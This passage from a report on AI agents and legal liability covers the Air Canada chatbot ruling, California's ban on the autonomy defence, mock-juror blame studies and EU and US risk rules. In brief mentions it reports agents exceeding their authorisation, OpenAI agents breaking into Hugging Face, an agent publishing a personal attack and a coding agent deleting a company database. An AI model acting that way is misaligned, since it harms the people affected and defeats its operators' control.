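The purchase rule avoids much of what went wrong with permission prompts. Purchases are fairly rare, anyone can judge the total, and a fingerprint scan takes slightly more thought than clicking "OK". Approving could still become a habit for someone who buys several things a day. Users also may not feel more in control, since adding a confirmation step made no clear difference to that feeling in the travel-request experiment described earlier.

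A sign-in is harder to judge because the user approves it once, before knowing everything the dot will do on the site. It resembles Crane's token in this way, which his company created for one purpose but which also worked for many others. OpenAI's other rules still apply after the sign-in, and with the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password. But if a user signs in so that a dot can check one bill, the dot may still have access after it has checked the bill. Agents in 2026 have also acted beyond what anyone had authorised, including in security breaches that OpenAI has acknowledged.

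The company that runs a website also helps decide whether an agent can act there. Amazon moved to block Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site, and United Airlines has restricted agents' access to its booking systems, so a purchase may fail even after the customer has approved it.

OpenAI expects that people will eventually delegate purchases entirely by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance. A customer who allows up to $100 a week for groceries would set the budget and leave the choice of groceries to the dot. That could be a more deliberate use of authority than approving forty baskets without reading them, provided the payment system enforces the limit and the customer knows what counts as groceries.

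## Air Canada's chatbot: liability and blame when an AI system seems to act

Knowing who controls an agent's actions does not settle who has to pay when one of them causes harm. Courts decide this with rules that are mostly older than AI, and they have not been persuaded by the argument that a computer did it. Ordinary people are more willing to blame the software, but in experiments they also place some of the blame on the people closest to the incident, including the victim.

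The best-known case concerns an airline's chatbot and a claim for 880 Canadian dollars.

### The advice and the award

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the part of the reply reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy excluded claims made after the journey.

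Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. Nobody produced evidence of whether they discussed claiming the fare retroactively. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17 and was still asking for it in February. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay.

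The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. Negligent misrepresentation has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a customer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy page |
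| Air Canada made it negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no reason to trust one part of a website less than another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare |

Air Canada pointed to the link but did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy.

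The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88, which is $20 more, because the tribunal made two $10 errors. It put the cost of the two tickets at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the cost of the outbound flight at the reduced fare, with taxes, at $474.23 instead of $464.23.

The chatbot had no authority to change the airline's fare policy, and the tribunal did not assume otherwise. But the award left Moffatt in roughly the same position as an accurate reply would have, with two tickets at the bereavement fare.

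The invented shop's chatbot told a customer that it had approved her $400 refund. She would have a harder case than Moffatt, who spent money relying on what Air Canada's chatbot told him. She would have to show that the message caused her a loss, for example because it led her to drop a dispute with her bank that she would have won. If staff would have refused her claim anyway and she did nothing differently because of the message, she would have been disappointed but would not have lost anything.

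### What Air Canada actually argued

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Accounts of the case usually attribute his wording about a separate legal entity to the airline.

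Several accounts of the case wrongly say that Air Canada asserted its chatbot was a separate entity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, repeats the mistake from a BBC article. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, makes it too, despite quoting the relevant passage in full. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a law firm's note on the case, correctly reports that the tribunal found the airline's argument amounted to this claim.

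The airline's real argument was hardly better, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their staff tell customers. But the employee who made it may not have been a lawyer, and the dispute was over less than $1,000, so the argument looks more like a stock denial than a theory about machines.

No one presented evidence of how the chatbot worked. Sookman later added that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, Air Canada had not used AI to build it. If that is correct, the wrong sentence was probably part of a script that a person had written or failed to update, and the case concerned ordinary web content, although it is famous as a case about AI.

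Evidence about the chatbot might have changed the result. Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness as well as a false statement, so Sookman suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that it had not been careless. It could also have brought its supplier into the case. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* explains that an airline that had bought a chatbot platform could claim a contribution from the seller, which would presumably reply that the airline had trained the product badly. Courts in Ontario, where the firm practises, had not decided whether the seller also owes a duty of care to its customers' customers.

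The principle behind the ruling dates back at least to 1972, when an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. A Canadian judge later wrote, in a line Sookman quotes, that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." The courts in these cases reasoned that a program is its owner's tool and has no will of its own, so any intention must come from the people who programmed and used it. This is less obvious for an agent that picks a course of action nobody had thought of than for a script, and legislators have begun to worry that defendants may use the difference to avoid liability.

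### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants from using the argument that people attribute to Air Canada. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff blames for harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The ban leaves defendants free to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had feared that it would keep out evidence on these three subjects, but the law as enacted expressly allows it. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case.

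Suppose a California court heard a negligence claim over the blog post in which the agent MJ Rathbun attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh. The operator could not answer that the agent had acted by itself. But the operator could argue any of the following:

- the post did not cause the harm, because the work Shambaugh lost (if he lost any) went elsewhere for another reason;
- nobody could have foreseen that an agent told to fix bugs would write a personal attack;
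- the model's developer, or strangers whose posts influenced the agent's instructions, were partly at fault.

The argument about foreseeability would use much the same facts as the autonomy defence that AB 316 forbids, namely that the agent did something its operator never requested. The agent's independence could end the case if autonomy were a defence, but under AB 316 it is only evidence about what the operator should have expected. An operator who let an agent publish without review and told it not to ask for instructions should have expected a fair amount of unrequested behaviour.

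The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, so the law mostly bars a defense that had not yet worked. The committee's one example of a defendant trying it was Air Canada, which may also be a poor fit for the law. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, and Air Canada's chatbot may not have qualified if it ran on a fixed script.

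### The trade commission and the tool comparison

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing American law makes companies responsible for what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes his remarks at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He criticised human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for results they had caused.

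He opposed new legislation for now and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need records of decision authority, showing who authorised a task, which permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

The FTC has begun to act in line with these remarks, although they are not a rule and a court might disagree with them. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that, five days after the remarks, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites connect the inquiry to agents that operated outside their test environments, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

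Ferguson's comparison works best when a company uses its own tool on its own instructions. Two years earlier, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce fake consumer reviews, because he thought it wrong to punish a developer for what third parties might do with a general-purpose product. The FTC has since cancelled that order. His two positions are consistent because both make the user of the tool responsible. But when a customer's agent causes damage, the developer could then argue that the customer was the one using it, so the principle that companies answer for their agents does not settle whether the developer or the customer is responsible.

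The comparison also assumes that somebody told the tool to act. As far as anyone has shown, nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Consumer protection law can handle this, since a company can mislead or harm consumers without meaning to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that agents' actions are not independent of their creators. But he said the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally gains access. It may not cover a company that merely failed to contain its agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites experts with similar doubts about how far American law covers rogue agents. This is a problem for the White House, which wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe.

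### Liability without carelessness in the European Union

Under negligence law, a careful company can avoid paying. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive instead imposes strict liability for some kinds of harm caused by products released from December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

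Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), computer scientists and lawyers who study how juries might handle harm from AI, point to two provisions of the directive. The first counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The second covers cases where several companies are liable for the same damage. The injured person can hold them liable "jointly and severally", which means that any one of them can be made to pay the full amount and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. No American state has enacted strict liability for AI products.

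The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial loss, or data that people use for their work. Moffatt's overpriced tickets would fall outside it, and so would the booking records that PocketOS lost when a coding agent deleted its database. A person whose agent erased family photographs might have a claim. Customers in Europe will still depend on contract and consumer law for most mistaken promises that chatbots make.

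### Whom mock jurors blame

None of these laws lets a court find an AI system at fault, because an AI system is not a legal person and has nothing to pay damages with. People may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens to that blame when a court tells jurors to leave the AI out when assigning fault.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, making 398 judgments in all. The accidents were a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. After some training in negligence law, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault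 again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Counting judgments rather than people, the share was 97 of 389 (25%). That share ranged from under 10% for the weight-loss plan to nearly 40% for the manuscript.

The jurors' explanations show two quite different ideas of what the AI was. One juror assigned the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first", and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but recognized that the deployer had the decision authority, because the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

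The researchers found little sign that people who see more agency in AI blame it more. Participants who credited the AI products they use every day with more planning and self-control assigned, at most, slightly more fault to the AI in the stories (a correlation of 0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25). The link could be somewhat stronger, because the measure of perceived agency was not very reliable and concerned different products from the ones in the accidents. Still, a juror can evidently blame a program for deleting the files without thinking of ChatGPT as a planner.

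### One allocation in numbers

Three of the jurors happened to begin with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript, then went separate ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

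Juror A moved all of the AI's 15% share to the company that deployed it. Juror B scaled up the deployer's, user's and victim's shares proportionally, dividing each by 0.85 so that they added up to 100%. Juror C raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10, and lowered the deployer's.

Nguyen and colleagues define blame leakage as the part of the AI's share that goes to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. The absolute measure counts all of it, on the assumption that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, as in Juror A's answer. By this measure, 8 points leak in B's answer and 25 in C's. The proportional measure counts only what the victim and the user receive beyond a proportional rescaling like B's. By this measure, nothing leaks in B's answer, while C still gives the victim about 13 points too many and the user about 4.

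Among the judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 of 97 (73%) showed leakage on the absolute measure and 26 of 95 (27%) on the proportional one. The lower figure is better evidence because the higher one rests on the disputed assumption that deployers should answer for everything their systems do. American courts usually rescale the remaining shares in proportion when one of the parties at fault can't pay. Even 27% may be too high. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still available to blame, so some of the movement may be ordinary second thoughts. Real jurors also deliberate together, and nobody invites them to blame the AI first.

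Where leakage does occur, it can cost a victim a lot. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, and each defendant pays only its own share. On Juror A's figures, the victim is owed $90,000, including $55,000 from the deployer. On Juror C's figures, the victim is owed $75,000, including $30,000 from the deployer. If the user has no money, the victim collects only the deployer's share.

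Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Juror C's victim could then collect the full $75,000 from the deployer. The rule would not restore the $15,000 that shifted to the victim, and in 23 of the 97 judgments blame shifted only to the victim.

In a last round, the researchers tested whether sympathetic jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company to get the victim paid. They taught some jurors a legal rule that denies compensation to victims who are at least 50% at fault, and showed them what their percentages meant in money. Only 10 of these jurors' 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of it. One juror who crossed it cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

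### When the human teammate gets more of the blame

Almost two thirds of the mock jurors never blamed the AI at all, so the public does not seem eager to excuse companies. In some settings, people hold a person more responsible because an AI was involved.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about two partners who processed bank loans together and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Either both partners were human or one was an AI, and nothing showed which partner had caused the mistake. Participants then rated how responsible a human partner was on a 100-point scale. In some versions, they imagined being that person.

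The human partner of an AI was always rated 7 to 14 points more responsible than the human partner of another human. In the first experiment, people who imagined being the loan officer rated their own responsibility at 47.8 when they worked with an AI and 40.8 when they worked with a colleague. This is striking because people usually like to shift blame, and they could easily have blamed the AI.

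The researchers attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as confined to its role and the human as free to question or override it. How much of a mind they saw in the AI did not explain the effect. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and participants only imagined making mistakes, which causes less guilt than actually making them, but the result appeared in all four experiments.

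In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) directly varied the AI's autonomy in stories where an AI hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. British and American participants rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
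| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money; the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People shifted blame to the AI once it chose the illegal method, and giving it a goal of its own made no further difference. They still judged it less harshly than a human. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human's blame rose to about 94.

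These results are consistent with those of Nyilasy and colleagues if people's judgments depend on who they think made the harmful choice. Participants assumed the human made it in the loan stories, where this was left unclear, whereas the bank stories made it clear who did.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that had developed the AI to the story. In one version the developer had skipped the security tests, and in another it had run them and ignored the results. In both, participants judged the developer an important cause of the losses, though it was far removed from the theft. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. People can therefore still see a company's part in the harm when its AI seems to act for itself. But the stories stated what the developer had done wrong, and real victims often don't know what a company tested.

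In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, even though the user had done the same thing and participants only had one more component to consider. A company's lawyers could easily list several components in an AI system.

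### Moral crumple zones and agency laundering

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside.

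Most of the testers who approved commands for Anthropic's coding agent let a dangerous command through, so the arrangement was probably more at fault than any one of them. If this had happened at a real company, though, the log would have recorded that a named employee clicked "approve". The findings of Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that coworkers would have been inclined to blame that employee, who might well have agreed. Ferguson's audit trails can establish who gave permission, but not whether that person had a realistic chance of refusing it.

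A person can get most of the blame without being in a moral crumple zone. The driver in Benavides v. Tesla, for example, was pressing the accelerator himself.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe "agency laundering", in which the technology gets the blame instead of a person nearby. Someone hands a decision to an automated process, presents that process as neutral or reliable, and so obscures their own responsibility for the result. Using software to decide is not laundering by itself. The invented shop would be laundering agency if its manager set a rule to refuse nearly every claim above $50 and had the chatbot tell customers that "our AI has assessed your claim objectively". Customers would then dispute the assessment with the chatbot, although the manager's rule had caused the refusals.

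Air Canada is a poor example of a company shifting blame onto an AI system by giving it apparent authority, since the airline never claimed that its chatbot knew better than its staff. News reports that said Grok itself had apologized came closer, although xAI had not asked for them. The juror who excused a company because it "wasn't directly involved" shows how blame can shift away from a company. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer once they knew what it had neglected, which suggests that the remedy is to tell people who set the system up and how.

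### The case for treating AI systems as agents in law

Courts have so far treated software as a tool, and Ferguson wants them to continue. There is also a respectable case for treating an AI system as a kind of agent or employee and holding its principal, the party it acts for, liable for whatever it does. This approach would hold the company liable because its system acted, whereas the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada would have made the chatbot responsible instead of the airline.

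This approach is modeled on vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. An injured customer would not have to find the engineer who wrote a bad instruction or prove that testing was inadequate. The approach suits incidents in which nobody chose the harmful act, where it is harder to compare the AI system to a tool.

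It would also stop the leakage that Nguyen and colleagues measured, because an employer takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. They cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If the same rule covered AI systems, every juror's 15% for the AI would go where Juror A put it.

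They also argue that a company should not become less liable for the same work when it replaces an employee with an AI agent, because lower liability would give companies an incentive to replace staff.

A customer misled by a chatbot might also rely on the legal rule of apparent authority. Under this rule, a company is bound by a representative's promise if the company's own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe that the representative could make it. A shop that puts a chatbot on its refunds page and lets it write "I've approved your refund" has arguably given customers reason to believe that the chatbot can approve refunds. The customer could then claim the $400 itself, without having to prove carelessness or a loss from relying on the message, as she would for negligent misrepresentation. The shop could easily protect itself by having the chatbot explain that staff decide on refunds.

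This approach faces serious objections. Vicarious liability normally requires that the employee did something wrong, so courts would need a standard for how a reasonable AI system behaves. Employers can also avoid liability when an employee was pursuing purely private ends. A company might argue the same about an agent that went outside its task, which would bring back the autonomy defence that California has just abolished. The approach also does not obviously help with laws that require intent. Courts would still have to decide whether an agent can intend to break into a computer before deciding whether its intention counts as the company's.

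Defenders of the tool approach can add that it gives the right answer in the cases courts have heard so far. Moffatt was compensated without anyone having to define what a chatbot is. Strict product liability would make even careful companies liable, at least for injuries and property damage, without treating software as an employee.

The hardest problem is identifying the principal. An airline's chatbot clearly works for the airline. An OpenClaw agent works for the person who set it up, but runs on one company's model and may take instructions from a file that belongs to another. Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in some discrimination cases. If the principal were always the user, someone who gave a shopping agent a $100 grocery budget might have to answer for anything it bought outside that budget, even if the payment system should have stopped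 the purchase. It would be fairer to make the user answer for their instructions, and the company for the limits that only the company could enforce.

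## European and American law: how rules classify AI products by risk

Liability rules, including California's ban on the autonomy defence, apply once somebody has suffered harm. Other laws impose duties beforehand, such as testing, notices and human oversight, so legislators must define which products they cover. They can classify products by appearance, meaning how human-like a product seems and whether it keeps up a relationship with its user, or by the decisions a product makes or helps to make. The European Union and Colorado mostly use decisions, while California's law on companion chatbots uses appearance. The same product can therefore be covered under one approach but not the other.

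### What "autonomy" does in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Autonomy therefore helps determine whether the Act applies, but not how it classifies a system's risk. An agent that sorts holiday photos without supervision and a program that scores job applicants when a recruiter presses a button both fit the definition, but only the scoring program is high-risk.

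The definition also leaves out some software with real authority. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every automated decision-making system is an AI system. The payment code in the invented shop has full authority over refunds of up to $50, but it only applies a rule that a manager wrote, so by itself it would probably fall outside the Act.

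An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within these areas, only the listed uses count. Approving shop refunds isn't one of them, so the chatbot that wrote "I've approved your refund" isn't high-risk, even if customers firmly believe it made the decision.

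The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and advertising. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) objects that this effectively presumes broadly marketed products to be high-risk, since many companies mention recruitment or legal research when they advertise general-purpose AI.

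That is a burden, but it also gives sellers a reason not to exaggerate. Presto and Air AI could expect to gain customers or investors by overstating what their software did without human help. A European vendor that claims its AI picks the best hires will struggle to argue later that the software only sorts files.

A deployer can take on the developer's duties too. If an employer buys an assistant that answers questions about leave and sets it up to rank job applicants, it changes the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the original developer must then help the employer, for example by explaining known failures, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

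### The exemption for systems that do not influence the decision

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list, on the reasoning that they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
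- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work, such as looking up the relevant law.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work.

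The Commission's examples show that small differences in what software does can determine whether it is exempt. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can be exempt, but software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" generally can't, because the label is already a judgment. A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has set the tasks and qualifications, but not if it chooses the qualifications itself. This makes sense because choosing the qualifications already rules out some applicants.

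Adding a person to the process does not exempt a tool from the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks job applicants for recruiters. Recruiters may override the tool, but it is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, software flags applicants as "high risk" after a background check. Human review is "formally part of the process", but employers may exclude flagged applicants before anyone opens their files.

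Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and a recruiter has time to read only the 40 applications with the highest scores. She chooses ten people to interview and rejects the other 30. The remaining 360 people, 92% of the 390 who are unsuccessful, are ruled out by their scores alone. The recruiter can override the ranking, but that doesn't help them because she never sees their names.

The draft guidelines treat agents the same way. A company might build a recruitment agent from one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the vacancy and a third that drafts invitations. Each module might look procedural, but if together they materially influence decisions about individual people, they count as one high-risk system and none keeps an exemption. Without this rule, a company could escape the Act by splitting a ranking tool into modules that each look harmless.

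Independence alone does not make an agent high-risk. The 2026 amendments list "Agentic AI" among technical codes, but these codes describe the expertise of the bodies that inspect AI systems. They do not affect an agent's risk class. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list ordinary programming.

### Human oversight under Article 14

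Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, even though autonomy played no part in the classification. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

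Article 14 also requires that supervisors can remain aware of automation bias. This resembles an instructed limit, except that it applies to a person. Anthropic's testers had an enforced power to refuse each command, but 86% still approved a dangerous one. A developer could formally meet the requirement with a training slide and a stop button. The share of deliberately planted errors that supervisors catch after several hours of work would be better evidence.

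### Dates, and a ban based on output

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to start in August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the dates that now apply and those of the American laws discussed below.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | California's companion chatbot law |
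| August 2, 2026 | The EU duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| December 2, 2026 | The EU ban on certain systems that generate sexual images |
| January 1, 2027 | Colorado's law on automated decisions, unless a court delays it |
| December 2, 2027 | EU high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | EU high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

If a system is already on sale when its rules take effect, the rules do not apply until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant-ranking tool released in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years if the company makes only small updates.

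The classification guidelines are also still a draft. The Commission published them on May 19, 2026, and took comments until July 23. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

According to the law firm COBALT, the postponement did not cover Article 50's duty to disclose. This duty applies to systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that they are AI. It is one of the few parts of the Act that depend on how a product interacts with its users, but it corrects only the false belief that they are dealing with a person. The customer with the $400 claim would learn that she was talking to an AI system but could still wrongly think that it had approved her refund.

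The ban on sexual images, which applies from December 2, 2026, covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It does not depend on a system's appearance or decisions. A developer breaks the ban by offering a system for generating such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. This division of responsibility fits the way control was split in the Grok case. The part of the ban that protects adults does not cover partly nude pictures that leave intimate parts hidden, so many of the swimsuit images that Grok published would have been outside it.

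### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice had already ruled on the argument that software only provides advice. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the case only as OQ, after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA for her data and an explanation. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

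The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21), the court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

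The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the score had a significant effect. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score as an automated decision, and the lender usually could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

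In this report's terms, the judges placed decision authority with whoever settled the outcome in practice, and gave little weight to who formally granted or refused the loan. Their reasoning did not depend on SCHUFA having a chatbot, a persona or even AI. But the ruling does not make every score a decision. A lender that reads the whole file and often lends to people with low scores may not be drawing strongly on those scores.

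The ruling does not ban credit scoring. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The AI Act also lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so a company like SCHUFA will have duties under both laws.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new version on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), which noted that a lawsuit by xAI might delay when the new law takes effect.

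The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data to produce output for use in decisions about individuals. Its definition mentions neither autonomy nor human-likeness. The bill's duties apply when the technology materially influences a consequential decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services.

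To "materially influence" a decision, an output must be more than a trivial factor in making it and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options. Clerical uses do not count. A score meets this standard if a recruiter uses it to choose which 40 applications to read, but not if she looks at it only after choosing whom to interview.

Colorado's test depends on how a deployer uses the software, while the EU's classification depends mainly on the use the developer intends. Two Colorado employers could buy the same tool for ranking job applicants, and the law might cover only one of them. In the EU, the tool would be high-risk even if every recruiter ignored its rankings.

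The law expressly excludes a chat tool that answers questions, makes recommendations or generates content if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and it has a usage policy that prohibits such use. A chatbot's friendly manner doesn't affect whether it is excluded.

If a covered decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the role the technology played in it. Of the rules discussed here, this disclosure requirement comes closest to correcting a false belief about who decided. The person can then request human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, the power to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. They must also look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's answer.

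This describes real oversight better than Article 14 does, because it covers how the reviewer behaves as well as what the reviewer can do. But the review comes late. In the example with 400 applicants, a person would look properly at a rejected application only after the applicant received the notice and requested a review, perhaps when somebody else already had the job.

### California's and China's rules for companions

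California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition does not depend on what the chatbot is allowed to do outside the chat.

The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, a company's operations, research or technical help. It also exempts video-game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss topics such as self-harm, and voice-operated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in users.

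An operator must disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the duties under Colorado's law.

China's internet regulator took a similar approach in its December 2025 draft rules for services that imitate human personality and communication and engage users emotionally. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

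### Three products under each law

Three hypothetical products show how differently these laws classify the same software. The first is a conversational workplace assistant with a name and a memory, which answers employees' questions about leave but cannot grant leave. The second is a score that ranks job applicants. It has no name or voice, and applicants never see it. The third is a companion app that exchanges text messages with lonely adults.

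| | Leave assistant | Applicant score | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems human-like | Yes | No | Yes |
| Influences decisions about people's access to work | No | Strongly | No |
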